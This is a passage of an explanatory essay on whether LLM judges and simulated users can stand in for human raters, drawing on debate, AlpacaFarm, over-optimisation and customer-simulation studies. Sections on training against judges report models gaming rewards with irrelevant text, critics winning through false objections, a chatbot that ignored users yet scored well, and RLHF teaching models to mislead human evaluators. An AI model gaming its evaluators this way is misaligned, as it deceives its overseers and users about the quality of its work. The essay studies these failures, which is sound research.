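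In the comparison with drug testing, debate is the drug, people are the patients, and the models are the animals. A researcher who had tested debate only on Claude Sonnet 4 might have abandoned it, while one who had tested it only on GPT-5.2 would have continued. Both models answered about 85% of the questions correctly before debate, so their accuracy could not have been used to predict how differently they would respond to it.

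The models knew far more than the people did, so comparing their gains in percentage points is unfair to the models. A model that starts at 93% has almost no room to improve compared with a person who starts at 41%. As a proportion of errors, debate removed 28% of people's (the error rate fell from 58.7% to 42.4%) and 37% of GPT-5.2's (from 15.2% to 9.6%). By that measure at least one model benefited as much as people did, so the claim in the paper's title that weaker AI models do not correct their judgments through debate is too sweeping. But prior knowledge can't explain why other models got worse.

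Carro and colleagues tried to remove the advantage by telling the models what to believe. Half the time the instructions gave a true general belief about the topic, and half the time a false one, such as that nobody has built a reliable supersonic aircraft. The five larger models then all began with between 50% and 54% correct, but debate affected them differently. It raised Gemini 2.5 Pro from 50.3% to 60.1% and GPT-4o from 53.8% to 60.9%. The other three hardly changed, with Claude Sonnet 4 going from 52.3% to 50.8%.

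The instructions also did not make a model ignorant in the way a person is. They told it to answer sincerely from the assigned point of view, but also to change its mind if the debate gave strong enough reasons. When these conflicted, a model might follow either one. When assigned a false belief, Claude Sonnet 4 chose the true claim 13% of the time before the debate and 8% afterwards. This may show that it was keeping to its role more than that it failed to follow the argument. Like the forced swim test, the method produces something that resembles the condition (here, a wrong answer) without its usual cause.

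Hiding information from a model may be a better way to make it imitate an ignorant judge. In 2024 Kenton and colleagues tested debate with and without hidden information across nine tasks. When the debaters could read an article that the judge could not see, most judges did better with debate than when they answered alone. When nothing was hidden, debate helped GPT-3.5 a little but made the weakest judge less accurate, as it did Gemini 1.5 Pro when that model judged debates between copies of itself.

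As a forecast for people, the second set of results suggested that debate would help little on questions like those about supersonic flight, where no article was hidden either. But people lacked the relevant facts, and debate supplied them. Carro and colleagues favour this explanation, and note that debate helped both human and model judges in an earlier study by Khan and colleagues, which used a hidden text. Model judges may thus be a reasonable stand-in for people who lack information but a poor one for people who hold mistaken beliefs. Researchers therefore have to choose the experimental setup carefully, as they do a strain of mouse in animal studies.

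Kenton and colleagues listed the lack of human judges as a limitation of their study. They also suspected that judging a debate is unfamiliar to models trained mainly to answer questions directly. If so, a disappointing result may be due to the judge's training, which would make it weak evidence about debate or about people.

In May 2026, Elasky and colleagues studied when debate helps a model judge. One model proposed a solution to a programming or logic problem, another criticised or endorsed it, and a weaker judge decided whether it was correct. Debate helped in three of five combinations of models, mainly because judges stopped accepting wrong solutions. In those three, the critic was better than the judge at telling right solutions from wrong ones, and the judge checked the critic's claims. In the other two, the critic had no clear advantage, and the judge tended to summarise the critic's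 objections without checking them.

Five combinations are too few to establish a rule, and no people took part. But a condition like this is more useful than an average effect, because researchers could test it on people. They could measure whether an AI critic spots errors that people miss and whether people check what it says. If the condition also held for people, experiments with models could help researchers choose which kinds of debate to try with people.

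Some comparisons between methods carried over from models to people. When Carro and colleagues combined the verdicts of several judges after a debate, giving more weight to confident verdicts produced the highest accuracy both for people (65.3%) and for panels of Claude Sonnet 4 (55.3%). Letting the judges discuss the debate afterwards helped neither group. But from before the debate to the weighted vote, people's accuracy rose by 19 points, while the models' rose by less than three, which could be chance. As in the simulated social science experiments, the models were a better guide to which method was best than to how much it would help.

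### Ranking training methods with simulated raters

The strongest positive case is *AlpacaFarm*, which Dubois, Li and colleagues (2023) built to let researchers compare training methods cheaply with simulated raters and then use the best one with real raters. The team started with a version of LLaMA 7B that they had trained on 10,000 example answers, and applied each method to it twice, once with simulated preference labels and once with human ones. Simulated raters then evaluated the first set of models, and people evaluated the second. Both compared the models' answers to 805 requests with those of an older OpenAI model.

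The team built 13 simulated raters from different language models, prompts and examples to imitate the disagreement between people, rather than simply choosing the model that agreed with people most. During training it also reversed 25% of the simulated raters' labels at random to imitate each person's inconsistency. Without the reversals, the simulated raters matched the majority of three human raters 65% of the time, compared with 66% for another person. The labels with added noise cost $6 per thousand, about a fiftieth of the price of human labels.

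Adding errors on purpose made the simulation more accurate about training. A single GPT-4 prompt matched the human majority at least as often as the 13 simulated raters did, and it was much more consistent. But with its labels, models kept improving the harder the team optimised them against the reward model. With human labels, they improved up to a point and then got worse, and the noisy simulated labels reproduced this. The single prompt's labels also made generating 1,024 answers and keeping the one with the highest reward look much better than reinforcement learning, when reinforcement learning did better with human labels. So the single prompt agreed with people at least as well as the simulated raters on individual answers, but it was wrong about which method to use.

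Dubois and colleagues suspect that inconsistent labels produce a worse reward model, which then fails sooner when a model is trained against it. Simulated raters without human inconsistency hide that failure, so predicting results with human raters requires simulating the inconsistency too.

With the noisy raters, the simulation ranked the methods well. The table shows how much each one changed the starting model's win rate, in percentage points:

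| Method | Simulated raters | People |
|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement learning | +10.1 | +10.8 |
| Keep the best of 1,024 answers | +8.3 | +6.4 |
| Train on the best answers to new requests | +5.2 | +1.4 |
| Train on more example answers | +2.5 | −3.6 |
| Train on the preferred answer in each pair | −0.1 | −6.4 |

The five methods rank in the same order in both columns, but simulated raters and people disagreed about which ones are worth using. Simulated raters found the last method harmless and saw a gain from more examples, while people judged both resulting models worse than the starting one. Each win rate has a standard error of about 1.7 points, so some of these differences may be chance. A developer could still trust this simulation to pick the best method, but would need people to confirm that a weaker method was an improvement.

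The paper emphasises a rank correlation of 0.98 between the simulated and human results. This covers 11 systems, including GPT-4 and a LLaMA model with no training in following instructions, which almost any judge could tell apart. Among the six models the team trained itself, including the starting model, the correlation was 0.94, which is still high, but six models are a small sample.

Schultzberg shows that pooling different kinds of change can make an evaluation look much better than it is. Suppose that one kind of change usually raises both the judge's score and the outcome, another kind usually lowers both, and score and outcome are unrelated within each kind. The evaluation is then useless for choosing between changes of the same kind, but the R² between score and outcome across both kinds can be 0.81. A judge that ranks strong models above weak ones may likewise be no help in choosing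 between two versions of the same chatbot.

Not every mismatch in AlpacaFarm was an error in the simulation. People preferred the small model trained by reinforcement learning to ChatGPT, by win rates of 55.1% to 52.9%, while the simulated raters preferred ChatGPT, by 61.4% to 46.8%. The team doubts that the small model was better, because they had told ChatGPT to keep its answers short and the human raters liked long ones. The simulated raters also liked long answers, though apparently not enough to put the small model ahead.

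A simulation that is good for comparing methods can be bad at supplying training labels. When people judged the trained models, the one trained on labels from the 13 noisy raters won 43% of comparisons, slightly less than the starting model's 44%. The one trained on GPT-4's consistent labels won 50%, and the one trained on human labels won 55%. The noisy raters were the better proxy for comparing methods and GPT-4 was the better one for supplying labels, but agreement with people on individual answers would not have shown this.

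The experiment was also an easy test. The requests were simple and needed only one reply, and every method began with the same small model. The simulated raters were based on models much more capable than the ones they judged, which Dubois and colleagues acknowledge won't be true for a developer building the most capable model yet. They propose that researchers choose a method in simulation, then train the model they will release on human labels. Critics of replacement could accept that plan, since it uses simulation only to choose the method.

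## What happens when a model is selected or trained against a proxy?

Supporters of simulated raters can argue that these raters are better value than people, even if they are a weaker proxy. AlpacaFarm's simulated labels cost about a fiftieth as much as human ones, so a developer could buy far more of them. Drug companies have made a similar trade for decades, using quicker and cheaper methods to test many more compounds.

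### How far volume makes up for a weaker proxy

Between 1950 and 2010, the cost of developing a new drug rose nearly 100-fold after inflation, even though the tools had become much more efficient. During the 1980s and 1990s, the number of compounds a chemist could make in a year rose perhaps 800-fold, and automated screening later cut the cost of testing them to a tenth. Scannell and Bosley (2016), in *When Quality Beats Quantity*, suggest that the tests may have become slightly worse at predicting what happens in patients, which could have cancelled out the gains.

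In their model, every candidate drug has one score on a test, such as an animal study, and another for how well it would do in patients. Both scores follow a normal distribution, and the correlation between them is the test's predictive validity. The company keeps only the candidates that score above a threshold on the test. If it wants one survivor from every 100 candidates, it sets the threshold about 2.3 standard deviations above the average. If it can test 1,000 candidates for each survivor, it can raise the threshold to 3.1. The model calculates what share of the survivors would succeed in patients.

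When successful drugs are rare, a change of 0.1 in the correlation can offset a 10-fold or even 100-fold change in the number of candidates tested. Scannell and Bosley think most drug researchers would consider a difference of 0.1 small or impossible to measure. If the correlation is very low, testing thousands of times more candidates barely helps.

A simpler case shows why. Suppose the company picks only the candidate with the best test score. Its expected result in patients is the correlation multiplied by that score. The best of 100 candidates scores 2.51 standard deviations above the average on the test, and the best of 1,000 scores 3.24. With a correlation of 0.5, the best of 100 gains 1.25 standard deviations in patients. With a correlation of 0.4, the best of 1,000 gains 1.30. Ten times as many candidates therefore just make up for the loss of 0.1, but further losses cost much more:

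| Correlation with the outcome | Candidates needed to gain 1.25 standard deviations |
|---|---|
| 0.5 | 100 |
| 0.4 | about 700 |
| 0.3 | about 40,000 |
| 0.2 | about 3 billion |

Suppose a developer uses raters to pick the best of many answers, and the answers cost almost nothing to produce. If human ratings correlate with the target at 0.5, an LLM judge that correlates at 0.4 is good value at a tenth of the price. A judge that correlates at 0.3 would have to cost about a four-hundredth as much as human ratings to be good value.

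Adding more weak tests is a poor remedy for a weak test. In one of Scannell and Bosley's examples, each test passes the top tenth of candidates. A single test with a correlation of 0.9 with outcomes in patients finds one successful drug for every 14 candidates screened, while three tests with correlations of 0.6 find one for every 70. A second test can even lower the success rate among the candidates that pass, if its results correlate closely with the first test's and poorly with outcomes in patients. A developer who checks one LLM judge against another could make the same mistake.

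Scannell and Bosley also suspect that the best tests fall out of use because they help companies find good drugs and move on to other diseases, leaving the diseases with poor tests. Something similar may happen in AI as models master tasks with checkable answers, leaving developers to work on tasks that only a judge can score.

### Why training is worse than screening

In the simple case above, choosing from more candidates always helps as long as the correlation is positive. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, give the formula for a proxy score that equals the true value, X, plus independent random noise, Z, with an average of zero. If both are normally distributed,

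expected true value = average + (score − average) × Var(X) / (Var(X) + Var(Z))

If the noise varies as much as the true values do, only half of any apparent gain is real, but answers with higher scores are still better on average.

Training differs from selection because it changes the candidates. Some drugs pass the forced swim test without treating depression, but their passing doesn't make the other drugs being tested more like them. When a language model gets a high reward for a bad answer, training makes similar answers more common.

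Most developers use a method that maximises the average reward minus τ × KL, where KL measures how far the trained model has moved from the original. The optimal solution multiplies the original probability of each answer by e^(r/τ), where r is the answer's reward, then rescales the probabilities to sum to one. Suppose that one answer in 1,000 has a flaw that the judge mistakes for a strength and scores 2 points higher than all the others. With τ = 0.2, training makes such answers about 22,000 times more likely relative to the rest, and 96% of the trained model's answers will have the flaw. If the developer instead picked the highest-scoring of 16 answers from the original model, 1.6% of the chosen answers would have the flaw.

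Validation before training could easily miss this, because the judge would be right about 99.9% of the original answers.

### The curve that rises and then falls

Over-optimisation means raising a proxy's score so far that the target stops improving or gets worse. Measuring it with people would have required a huge number of labels, so Gao and colleagues at OpenAI replaced them with a reward model with 6 billion parameters, which they called the "gold" model. It labelled 100,000 comparisons, and the team used 90,000 of them to train smaller reward models as proxies. They then optimised a language model against each proxy and used the gold model to score its answers.

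They optimised in two ways, by reinforcement learning and by best-of-n, which generates n answers and keeps the one that the proxy scores highest. They measured how far the answers had moved from those of the starting model by d, the square root of KL. For best-of-n, KL is ln n − (n − 1)/n. The gain in the gold score, R, followed these formulas:

best-of-n: R = d(α − βd)

reinforcement learning: R = d(α − β ln d)

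Here α describes how quickly the gold score rises at the start, and β how strongly the proxy's errors lower it later. Both depend on the proxy's size and the number of labels. In best-of-n, the gold score peaks at d = α/(2β) and returns to its starting level at twice that distance. In reinforcement learning, it returns to that level at about 2.7 times the peak distance.

With invented values of α = 1 and β = 0.25, best-of-n gives:

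| Answers to choose from | Gain in gold score |
|---|---|
| 10 | 0.83 |
| 150 | 1.00 |
| 1,000 | 0.95 |
| 60,000 | 0.66 |

In Gao and colleagues' experiments, choosing the answer the proxy scored highest out of 60,000 gave a worse result than choosing from ten. They picked their formula for this method, called best-of-n, using data up to n = 1,000, and it held when they tested it at n = 60,000. The proxy's score kept rising, so a developer who watched only that score would have seen steady progress.

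The researchers attribute the fall mainly to answers unlike any in the proxy's training data. Random noise of the kind in the earlier formula can't explain it. Among ordinary answers, for instance, longer ones may always be better, so the proxy rewards length even when answers are far too long. Length may also correlate with quality only because informative answers tend to be long, in which case padding an answer doesn't improve it. Raising HDL may have failed to prevent heart disease for a similar reason.

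Larger proxies and more labels raised the peak, but proxies trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons did little better than chance. The KL penalty worked no better than stopping early, though the team warned that this result might depend on their settings. Their formula for reinforcement learning predicts an extra gain of βd ln k from training in k rounds, with a new proxy and fresh labels each time, but they did not test this.

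The "human" in this experiment was simulated. Gao and colleagues acknowledge that their setup leaves out the difference between what raters choose and what people really want. They also note that reward models may resemble one another, so a proxy could match the gold model more closely than it would match people. Later work makes the curve more credible. Dubois and colleagues found a similar rise and fall with real human labels in AlpacaFarm. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the formula for reinforcement learning also fits methods that train on preference labels without a separate reward model, though it used GPT-4 in place of people.

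### What extra labels can buy

Gao and colleagues found no clear formula for the effect of the number of labels. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, propose one:

gain ∝ √(the smaller of ln M and K)

M is the number of comparisons used to train the reward model, which limits the information available about which answers are better. K is the largest KL divergence the developer allows, and it limits how far the language model can move towards those answers. The team tested the formula with a gold model of 70 billion parameters, proxies of up to 4 billion parameters and up to 300,000 comparisons. It accounted for 97% to 99% of the variation in the results.

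A logarithm grows slowly, so extra labels soon add little. Going from 100,000 comparisons to a million raises the possible gain by about 10%. If the cheaper labels come from a judge whose correlation with the target is 0.45 instead of 0.5, the lower correlation cancels that improvement. In the experiment, the gold model supplied both the labels and the final scores, so the formula doesn't account for a biased judge.

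The formula also implies that developers should increase K only in line with ln M. A million labels therefore justify only slightly more optimisation than 100,000. But a cheap judge also lowers the cost of further training, and continuing to train against the same judge is more dangerous than buying too many labels.

### Training against an LLM judge

Carro and colleagues did no training in their own debate experiment, but they cite two studies from 2026 that trained models against a weaker judge. In one of them, *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues gave a model difficult mathematics problems. A weaker model judged each solution eight times, and the reward was the share of verdicts in the solution's favour. The researchers had the correct answers but used them only for measurement.

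Accuracy rose to a peak of 72.6% and then fell, while the reward kept rising. The judge became steadily worse at telling right answers from wrong ones, and its written assessments shrank from about 3,000 words to 500. By 60% of the way through training, almost every solution contained text irrelevant to the mathematics that helped wrong answers win approval. A model rewarded for matching the correct answers reached 77.3%. On a task without known answers, a developer could not see where accuracy peaked and might train far past that point.

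The judge failed sooner when the team stopped it from reasoning before its verdict, and also when it compared two solutions instead of assessing one. The second result is worrying for preference labels, which are comparisons, although it comes from a single kind of task.

Debate helped. When the team also trained the same model as a critic, rewarded whenever the judge rejected a solution, accuracy peaked at 74.7% and stayed close to that level. But when critiques could be any length, the critic soon won almost every debate, including those about correct solutions. A limit of up to 150 words prevented this but left less room to explain a subtle error. Kenton and colleagues expect that models trained through debate will end up exploiting the judge unless developers restrict them in a similar way.

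In the other study, *RL on debate games shows proposal accuracy uplift alongside judge hacking* (Wells, Velja and colleagues, 2026), the critic did exploit the judge. As training went on, the judge increasingly rejected correct solutions because of false criticisms. This happened more slowly with a stronger judge. Yet the solutions kept getting more accurate with both judges. The results come from one run of each setup, so they need repeating.

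Training against a judge that rejects most correct solutions can still improve a model, because reinforcement learning depends on differences in reward. Suppose a judge accepts 20% of correct solutions and 5% of wrong ones. A correct solution then receives, on average, four times the reward of a wrong one. However, the developer could not use the same judge to measure how accurate the model had become.

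Elasky and colleagues also argue that wrongly approving an answer teaches the model that faulty reasoning is acceptable, while wrongly rejecting one only withholds a reward. Where debate helped in their experiment, it cut wrongful approvals by 7 to 10 percentage points and left wrongful rejections roughly unchanged. Gould, Martin and colleagues (2026) ran a small test in *Debate with self-play best-of-n optimization*, in which a judge picked the best of up to 20 answers to each of ten programming questions. The judge's approval rate rose and accuracy fell, but adding a critic removed this effect.

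### A judge that agrees and still fails

Unlike mathematics problems, most requests to a chatbot don't have correct answers. Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) studied such requests in *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, using a design like Gao's. They used a large model, gpt-oss-120b, as the gold judge, trained smaller judges to imitate its scores, and then trained chatbots against the smaller judges.

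| Judge used in training | Agreement with the gold judge (maximum 1) | Gold score of the trained chatbots |
|---|---|---|
| 14 billion parameters, scores directly | 0.88 | Fell as training continued |
| The same, with written criteria for each request | 0.90 | Fell as training continued |
| 4 billion parameters, reasons first | 0.85 | Fell as training continued |
| The same, also taught the gold judge's reasoning | 0.86 | Kept rising |

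A judge's agreement with the gold judge poorly predicted whether training against it would succeed. The judge with the highest agreement in the table failed, and the one that seemed to succeed had only slightly higher agreement than the judge listed above it. Among the judges that scored directly, using a larger one only delayed the failure, and adding a KL penalty didn't prevent it.

The apparent success was also a failure. The researchers read more than 100 answers from a chatbot trained against the last judge and found that it had stopped doing what users asked and had learned to write text that the gold judge scored highly anyway. They rewrote the gold judge's instructions to warn against this, but that did not fix the problem.

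A different LLM judge also failed to detect the problem. On Arena-Hard, a widely used benchmark, GPT-4.1 preferred this chatbot's creative writing to the comparison model's about 90% of the time. The chatbot, a Llama model with only 8 billion parameters, ranked above Gemini 2.5. Using a second LLM judge as an independent check would have given false reassurance, but a person reading a few of the answers would probably have noticed the problem at once.

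### Human raters are exploitable too

That last point doesn't show that people are safe judges. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) tested whether ordinary training makes a model more convincing to people without making it more accurate. They paid 35 people to check answers to questions about long passages, with three minutes per answer, and ten students to check computer programs, with ten minutes per program. The evaluators earned more for correct verdicts and did not know whether an answer came from the model before or after training.

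| Task | Rise in approval (points) | Evaluators' error rate before training | After training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, reward model for this task | 6.0 | 42.9% | 58.5% |
| Questions, general reward model | 9.4 | 40.8% | 48.2% |
| Programming | 14.3 | 31.3% | 45.7% |

The models' accuracy barely changed. In the first row, the evaluators did worse after training than the 50% they would have got by guessing between the two possible answers. On questions that the model got wrong both before and after training, the evaluators approved 41% of its answers before training and 65% after. More time might have helped them, but raters who label data for developers often work quickly too.

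The models had never trained on these evaluators' verdicts. The reward came from models that predicted human judgments for the questions, and from two simple tests for programming, chosen to resemble the students' own checks. The programming reward correlated with the students' verdicts at 0.59, almost as high as the students' correlation with one another (0.63). By that standard it was a good simulated rater, and a model trained against it learned to exploit weaknesses that real people shared. Checking the results with the same kind of people would have shown approval rising. Wen and colleagues could detect the problem because they had answers from people with no time limit and a full set of tests for the programs.

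LLM judges can also detect things that people miss. *Learning to Reason from Reference Samples Alone* (2026) trained a model to write summaries of medical research grants that would pass for real ones. Before training, its summaries fooled human experts 44% of the time and five LLM judges at most 4% of the time. Training raised the figure for experts to 55% and made the LLM judges much easier to fool. The judge used in training kept learning from the model's latest summaries, and its accuracy on them repeatedly fell and recovered.

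### Whether simulated raters fail sooner

An LLM judge will probably fail sooner than human raters would. In the experiment by Liu and colleagues, a chatbot could receive more than a million scores from the same unchanging judge. A person spending a minute on each score would need about 20,000 hours. The chatbot therefore has many more chances to hit on a rare error in the judge's scoring, and the error will still be there next time. Human raters differ from one another, and they can compare notes and become suspicious.

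Developers rarely train directly against people. They train against a reward model trained on people's labels, which is a fixed target, as a simulated human is. In AlpacaFarm, over-optimisation appeared with human labels but not with the more consistent labels from a single GPT-4 prompt. That doesn't prove the GPT-4 labels were safer, because GPT-4 was also used to judge the result and could have missed its own errors. A fair comparison would apply equal optimisation to each kind of rater and have experts with plenty of time assess both results.

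There is stronger evidence that simulated raters fail differently. The chatbot that ignored its users fooled LLM judges in a way most people could have spotted. In the study by Wen and colleagues, the models fooled people through human weaknesses that the simulated raters had reproduced. Making a judge more like a person may therefore replace errors an ordinary rater would catch with errors only an expert would catch.

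## Does a proxy stay valid for new people, new tasks and stronger models?

A developer can measure a judge's errors only on the people, tasks and models available at the time. Other users will bring other requests to the finished system, and a newer model will soon replace the judge. The same problem arises in medicine whenever a drug moves from animals to patients, or from trial patients to everyone else.

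### The extrapolator's circle

In *Across the Boundaries* (2008), the philosopher Daniel Steel described a problem he called the extrapolator's circle. Researchers can trust a mouse as a guide to patients only if they know that mice and patients are alike in the ways that matter. To learn that, they have to study patients, but if they learn enough about patients, they no longer need the mouse.

Steel's solution is to compare only part of the process. Researchers first identify the steps that lead from a cause to its effect in the animal. They then examine people only at the steps where the species are likely to differ. If any earlier difference must show up at a later step, they need to check only the later step.

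Steel's main example is aflatoxin, a poison from mould on nuts and grain, which causes liver cancer in rats but hardly ever in mice. Some liver enzymes turn aflatoxin into a compound that damages DNA, and others neutralise that compound. Mice neutralise it much faster than rats do. Human livers are more like rat livers at that step, so rats are the better model for humans. Researchers can establish this from tissue samples, without exposing anyone to aflatoxin.

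Critics doubt that researchers often know enough to do this. Jeremy Howick and two colleagues argued in 2013 that knowledge of mechanisms is usually incomplete and that a mechanism may work differently outside the laboratory. Researchers also need some knowledge of where the differences lie to choose which steps to compare. The developers of TGN1412 checked the step that seemed to matter most, the antibody's binding site, and found a perfect match. With aflatoxin, a disagreement between two animal models led researchers to the right step.

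Nobody can list the steps by which a person or a language model comes to prefer one answer to another, but some tasks have observable steps. A customer who contacts a company, for example, has to explain the problem, answer questions, react to mistakes and decide whether the result is acceptable. Researchers can compare real and simulated customers at each step.

### Simulated customers in four countries

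*Lost in Simulation* (Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues, January 2026) reports results for the same agent, GPT-4o, on all 115 of τ-bench's retail tasks with different models playing the customer. The agent completed 67.0% of the tasks when Claude Sonnet 3.7 played the customer and 75.9% when Claude Sonnet 4.5 did. Changing only the simulated customer therefore produced a nine-point difference that a company could have announced as an improvement in its agent.

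Such a disagreement shows that at least one simulator is wrong, but not which one. The team therefore recruited people in the United States, India, Kenya and Nigeria, about 40 in most groups, and gave each person four tasks from a set of 18. They had chosen the set by running each candidate task five times with GPT-4o as the customer and picking three tasks at each of the six possible success rates, from 0% to 100%. The agent's average success rate with the simulated customer was therefore 50% by design.

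With American participants, the agent succeeded 45.2% of the time. This is close to 50% only because errors in opposite directions partly cancelled out. The agent succeeded with people 30.8% of the time on tasks where it had always failed with the simulation, and 39.0% of the time on tasks where it had succeeded 60% of the time with the simulation. The absolute gap averaged 15.1 points across the six levels.

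Chance accounts for some of this gap. An agent that can complete a task 30% of the time has a 17% chance of failing five times in a row, and the team would then have classed the task as one it never completes. But the simulated results were the same for every group of participants, so chance can't easily explain why the gap was larger for some groups.

| Participants | Agent's success rate | Average gap from the simulation (points) |
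|---|---|---|
| Standard American English, all ages | 50.6% | 11.7 |
| African American English, all ages | 39.4% | 20.3 |
| Standard American English, 18–34 | 49.2% | 13.0 |
| African American English, 18–34 | 41.0% | 18.9 |
| India, 18–34 | 46.2% | 18.9 |
| Nigeria, 18–34 | 43.7% | 17.6 |
| Kenya, 18–34 | 43.5% | 15.6 |

The simulation was less accurate for speakers of African American English in all three age groups, much as Pew's simulated survey respondents were for Black adults. The order of the other countries is less certain, because with 40 people in a group even a perfect simulator would show a gap of about five points by chance, and the agent's success rates did not differ significantly between countries. Still, an average can mislead. The agent's overall success rate was closer to 50% with Indian participants than with Kenyans, yet the simulation fitted the Indians worse.

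Seshadri and colleagues also read 45 failed conversations with simulated customers and 45 with real ones. They blamed the agent alone for 49% of the failures in simulation but only 24% of those with people. In most of the rest, the customer had misunderstood something, been unclear or done only part of what the task required. A developer relying on the simulation would try to make the agent carry out requests more accurately, when people mainly needed it to handle unclear requests.

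### Whether stronger models make better customers

A study that Zhou and colleagues published in March 2026 is the best test so far of whether these problems shrink as models improve. They compared 31 simulators with people on the same tasks and with the same agent. Three separate batches of people completed all 165 tasks, so the team could also measure how closely one batch resembled another.

They rated each simulator from 0 to 100 on six kinds of resemblance and averaged the scores. People scored 92.7 when compared with other people, while the best simulator, DeepSeek-V3.1, scored 76.0. The table compares it with GPT-4o and UserLM-8B, a small model trained to imitate users.

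| Resemblance to people | People | DeepSeek-V3.1 | GPT-4o | UserLM-8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Writing style | 87.4 | 45.1 | 31.5 | 30.8 |
| Information given in each message | 97.9 | 86.6 | 84.4 | 50.8 |
| Asking for clarification | 88.0 | 74.5 | 74.6 | 56.8 |
| Reactions when things go wrong | 93.5 | 87.6 | 72.4 | 80.0 |
| Agent's success rate | 91.9 | 88.1 | 90.4 | 86.0 |
| Ratings of the agent | 97.4 | 74.3 | 73.7 | 67.4 |
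| Average | 92.7 | 76.0 | 71.2 | 62.0 |

The largest differences are in style. About 29% of people's messages were short, compared with 1% of GPT-4o's, and GPT-4o was polite three times as often as people. Whether these differences matter depends on the context of use. Although GPT-4o wrote little like a customer, it matched the agent's success rates with people almost as closely as another group of people did. GPT-5.1 had a better average than GPT-4o (73.5) but matched success rates less closely (82.8). A developer who chose a simulator by its average could therefore choose the wrong one for measuring how often an agent succeeds.

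GPT-4o's good result may not carry over either. On a similar measure, its average error was about 10 points in this larger study and 15 points among Americans in the study by Seshadri and colleagues, which used a weaker agent and fewer tasks. GPT-4o also wasn't typical. The agent in the larger study succeeded 63.6% of the time with people, but it succeeded more often with most general-purpose simulators, and almost 78% of the time with some.

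Zhou and colleagues found that more capable models were reliably better at simulating customers only within OpenAI's GPT series. They measured general capability by ratings from Chatbot Arena, a website where people vote on models' answers. The pattern probably didn't hold more widely because companies train assistants to be patient, clear and thorough, and customers often aren't. The simulators also rated the agent too generously afterwards. GPT-5.1 rated it as far more humanlike than the people who had talked to it did.

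The study included four models trained to imitate users. They scored between 46.9 and 67.2, while Qwen2.5-7B, a general model of about the same size as three of them, scored 69.5. Agents succeeded less often with the specialised models than with people. The researchers attributed this to the models' difficulty in following the instructions for their role, and UserLM-8B sometimes began by introducing itself as the customer-service agent. The study was not a fair test of whether such training helps, because the specialised models were small and the team trained none of them on its own human conversations, which it needed for the comparison. A larger model trained on other people's conversations with customer-service agents might do much better.

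Changing the prompt is easier, but the effects are hard to predict. When Zhou and colleagues told GPT-5-mini how real customers differ from simulated ones, some of its behaviour became more realistic, but its average score on 50 tasks fell from 70.9 to 64.6. Its error in predicting the agent's success grew from 18 points to 29. Seshadri and colleagues got better results from an instruction to be less polite, which reduced the gap for some of the groups that the simulation had fitted badly.

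The pattern of errors also changes with the task. *Human vs. Agent in Task-Oriented Conversations* (Wang, Geng and colleagues, 2025) compared 2,124 conversations by 146 people with 1,856 simulated ones. The users asked a chatbot for help planning a trip, a meal, a gift or a course of study. People usually worked through the plan step by step, while simulated users more often asked for the whole plan at once, except when choosing gifts. The two groups had a similar balance between exploring many options and pursuing one in depth. Some of the differences may come from the chatbots, because the simulated users talked only to GPT models and people talked to several companies' models.

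Even replacing one simulator with another of similar ability can undo earlier validation. Ezaki, Imura and Nishinari (2026), in *How a shared state is described determines whether AI agents synchronize*, put 17 copies of a model on an imaginary circle, told each where the others were, and let it move forward, move back or stay. Copies of a GPT model gathered when they received the positions as a few summary numbers, but not when they received them as a histogram. When each move covered the larger of two distances tested, copies of a Claude model gathered with the histogram but not with the summary numbers. The experiment involved no people, so it can't show which model behaved more like them. But a developer who has validated a prompt with one model has little reason to assume it will work the same way with another.

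### When the model has already seen the test

Seshadri and colleagues chose GPT-4o partly because OpenAI released it in May 2024, a month before τ-bench appeared. They could not tell whether Claude Sonnet 4.5 gave such different results because it was more capable or because its training data included the tasks. This uncertainty is common with newer models, because once researchers publish a validation study, later models may be trained on its questions and people's answers. Animal models don't have this problem, since publishing a trial's results doesn't change how mice respond to a drug.

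Suppose an LLM judge agrees with people on 90% of the comparisons it was trained on and 70% of those it wasn't. If it was trained on four fifths of a test, it will score 86% on the test but only 70% on new comparisons. The next model may have been trained on the whole test and score 90% without being any better on new comparisons. Researchers can avoid this by studying models older than the test, but then the most trustworthy results are about models that few developers still use.

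It is also hard to find out what a model has memorised. A reader of *Can frontier models autocomplete safety research*, an online article, noticed that one of its figures listed a paper from December 2025 as memorised by Claude Haiku 4.5, which Anthropic had released two months earlier. Unless a draft was already circulating, the model couldn't have memorised the paper, so the result was probably a good guess misclassified as memorisation.

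A safer method is to use events that happened after the model's training ended. *IdeaTaste* (2026) gave AI agents the research literature up to 2025, had them write more than 90,000 research proposals, and compared these with papers published in the same fields in 2026. The proposals often identified the right general direction but were much worse at finding an approach that researchers went on to use. In blind comparisons by experts, the AI proposals came closest to the papers in presentation and fell furthest behind in expected success. The study tested how well models choose research, which differs somewhat from judging other people's. Models trained on papers from 2026 will also need a new test based on papers from 2027.

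### Judging research proposals

Most people can tell whether a customer-service agent solved their problem, but few can judge a research proposal. AI companies want models that can judge proposals, because they want to automate AI safety research and a poor choice of project can waste months. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) presents Anthropic's test of this ability.

The team had Claude Opus 4.6 write 135 proposals for safety experiments and recruited ten researchers with six months to four years of experience in the field. Four researchers scored each proposal from 1 to 5, then discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores.

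At first, a preference implied by one researcher's scores matched another's only 53% of the time, when chance would give 50%. Agreement rose to 68% for preferences that a researcher still felt strongly confident about after the discussion. The team kept only these preferences, and only where the two scores differed by at least two points. For the remaining 92 pairs, it estimates that other researchers agree with the label 77% of the time. A more common calculation gives 83% but covers only 50 of the pairs.

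The best model, Claude Fable 5, chose the researchers' preferred proposal 60% of the time. With 92 pairs, the margin of error is about ten points, so Fable 5 was clearly worse than the researchers and perhaps slightly better than chance. The other models were close to chance, including Claude Opus 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, which were among the leaders on general tests of AI agents. As with simulated customers, models with greater general ability did not match people more closely.

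One cause may be easy to fix. Some pairs contained two answers to the same research question, and Baig and colleagues found that models focused on how well each proposal answered it, despite instructions not to. Fable 5 was right on 69% of the 74 pairs from different questions, which implies that it was right on only about four of the other 18. When the team removed the question, models did 17 points better on those 18 pairs. Reversing the order of the proposals could also change a model's stated probability by as much as 25 points.

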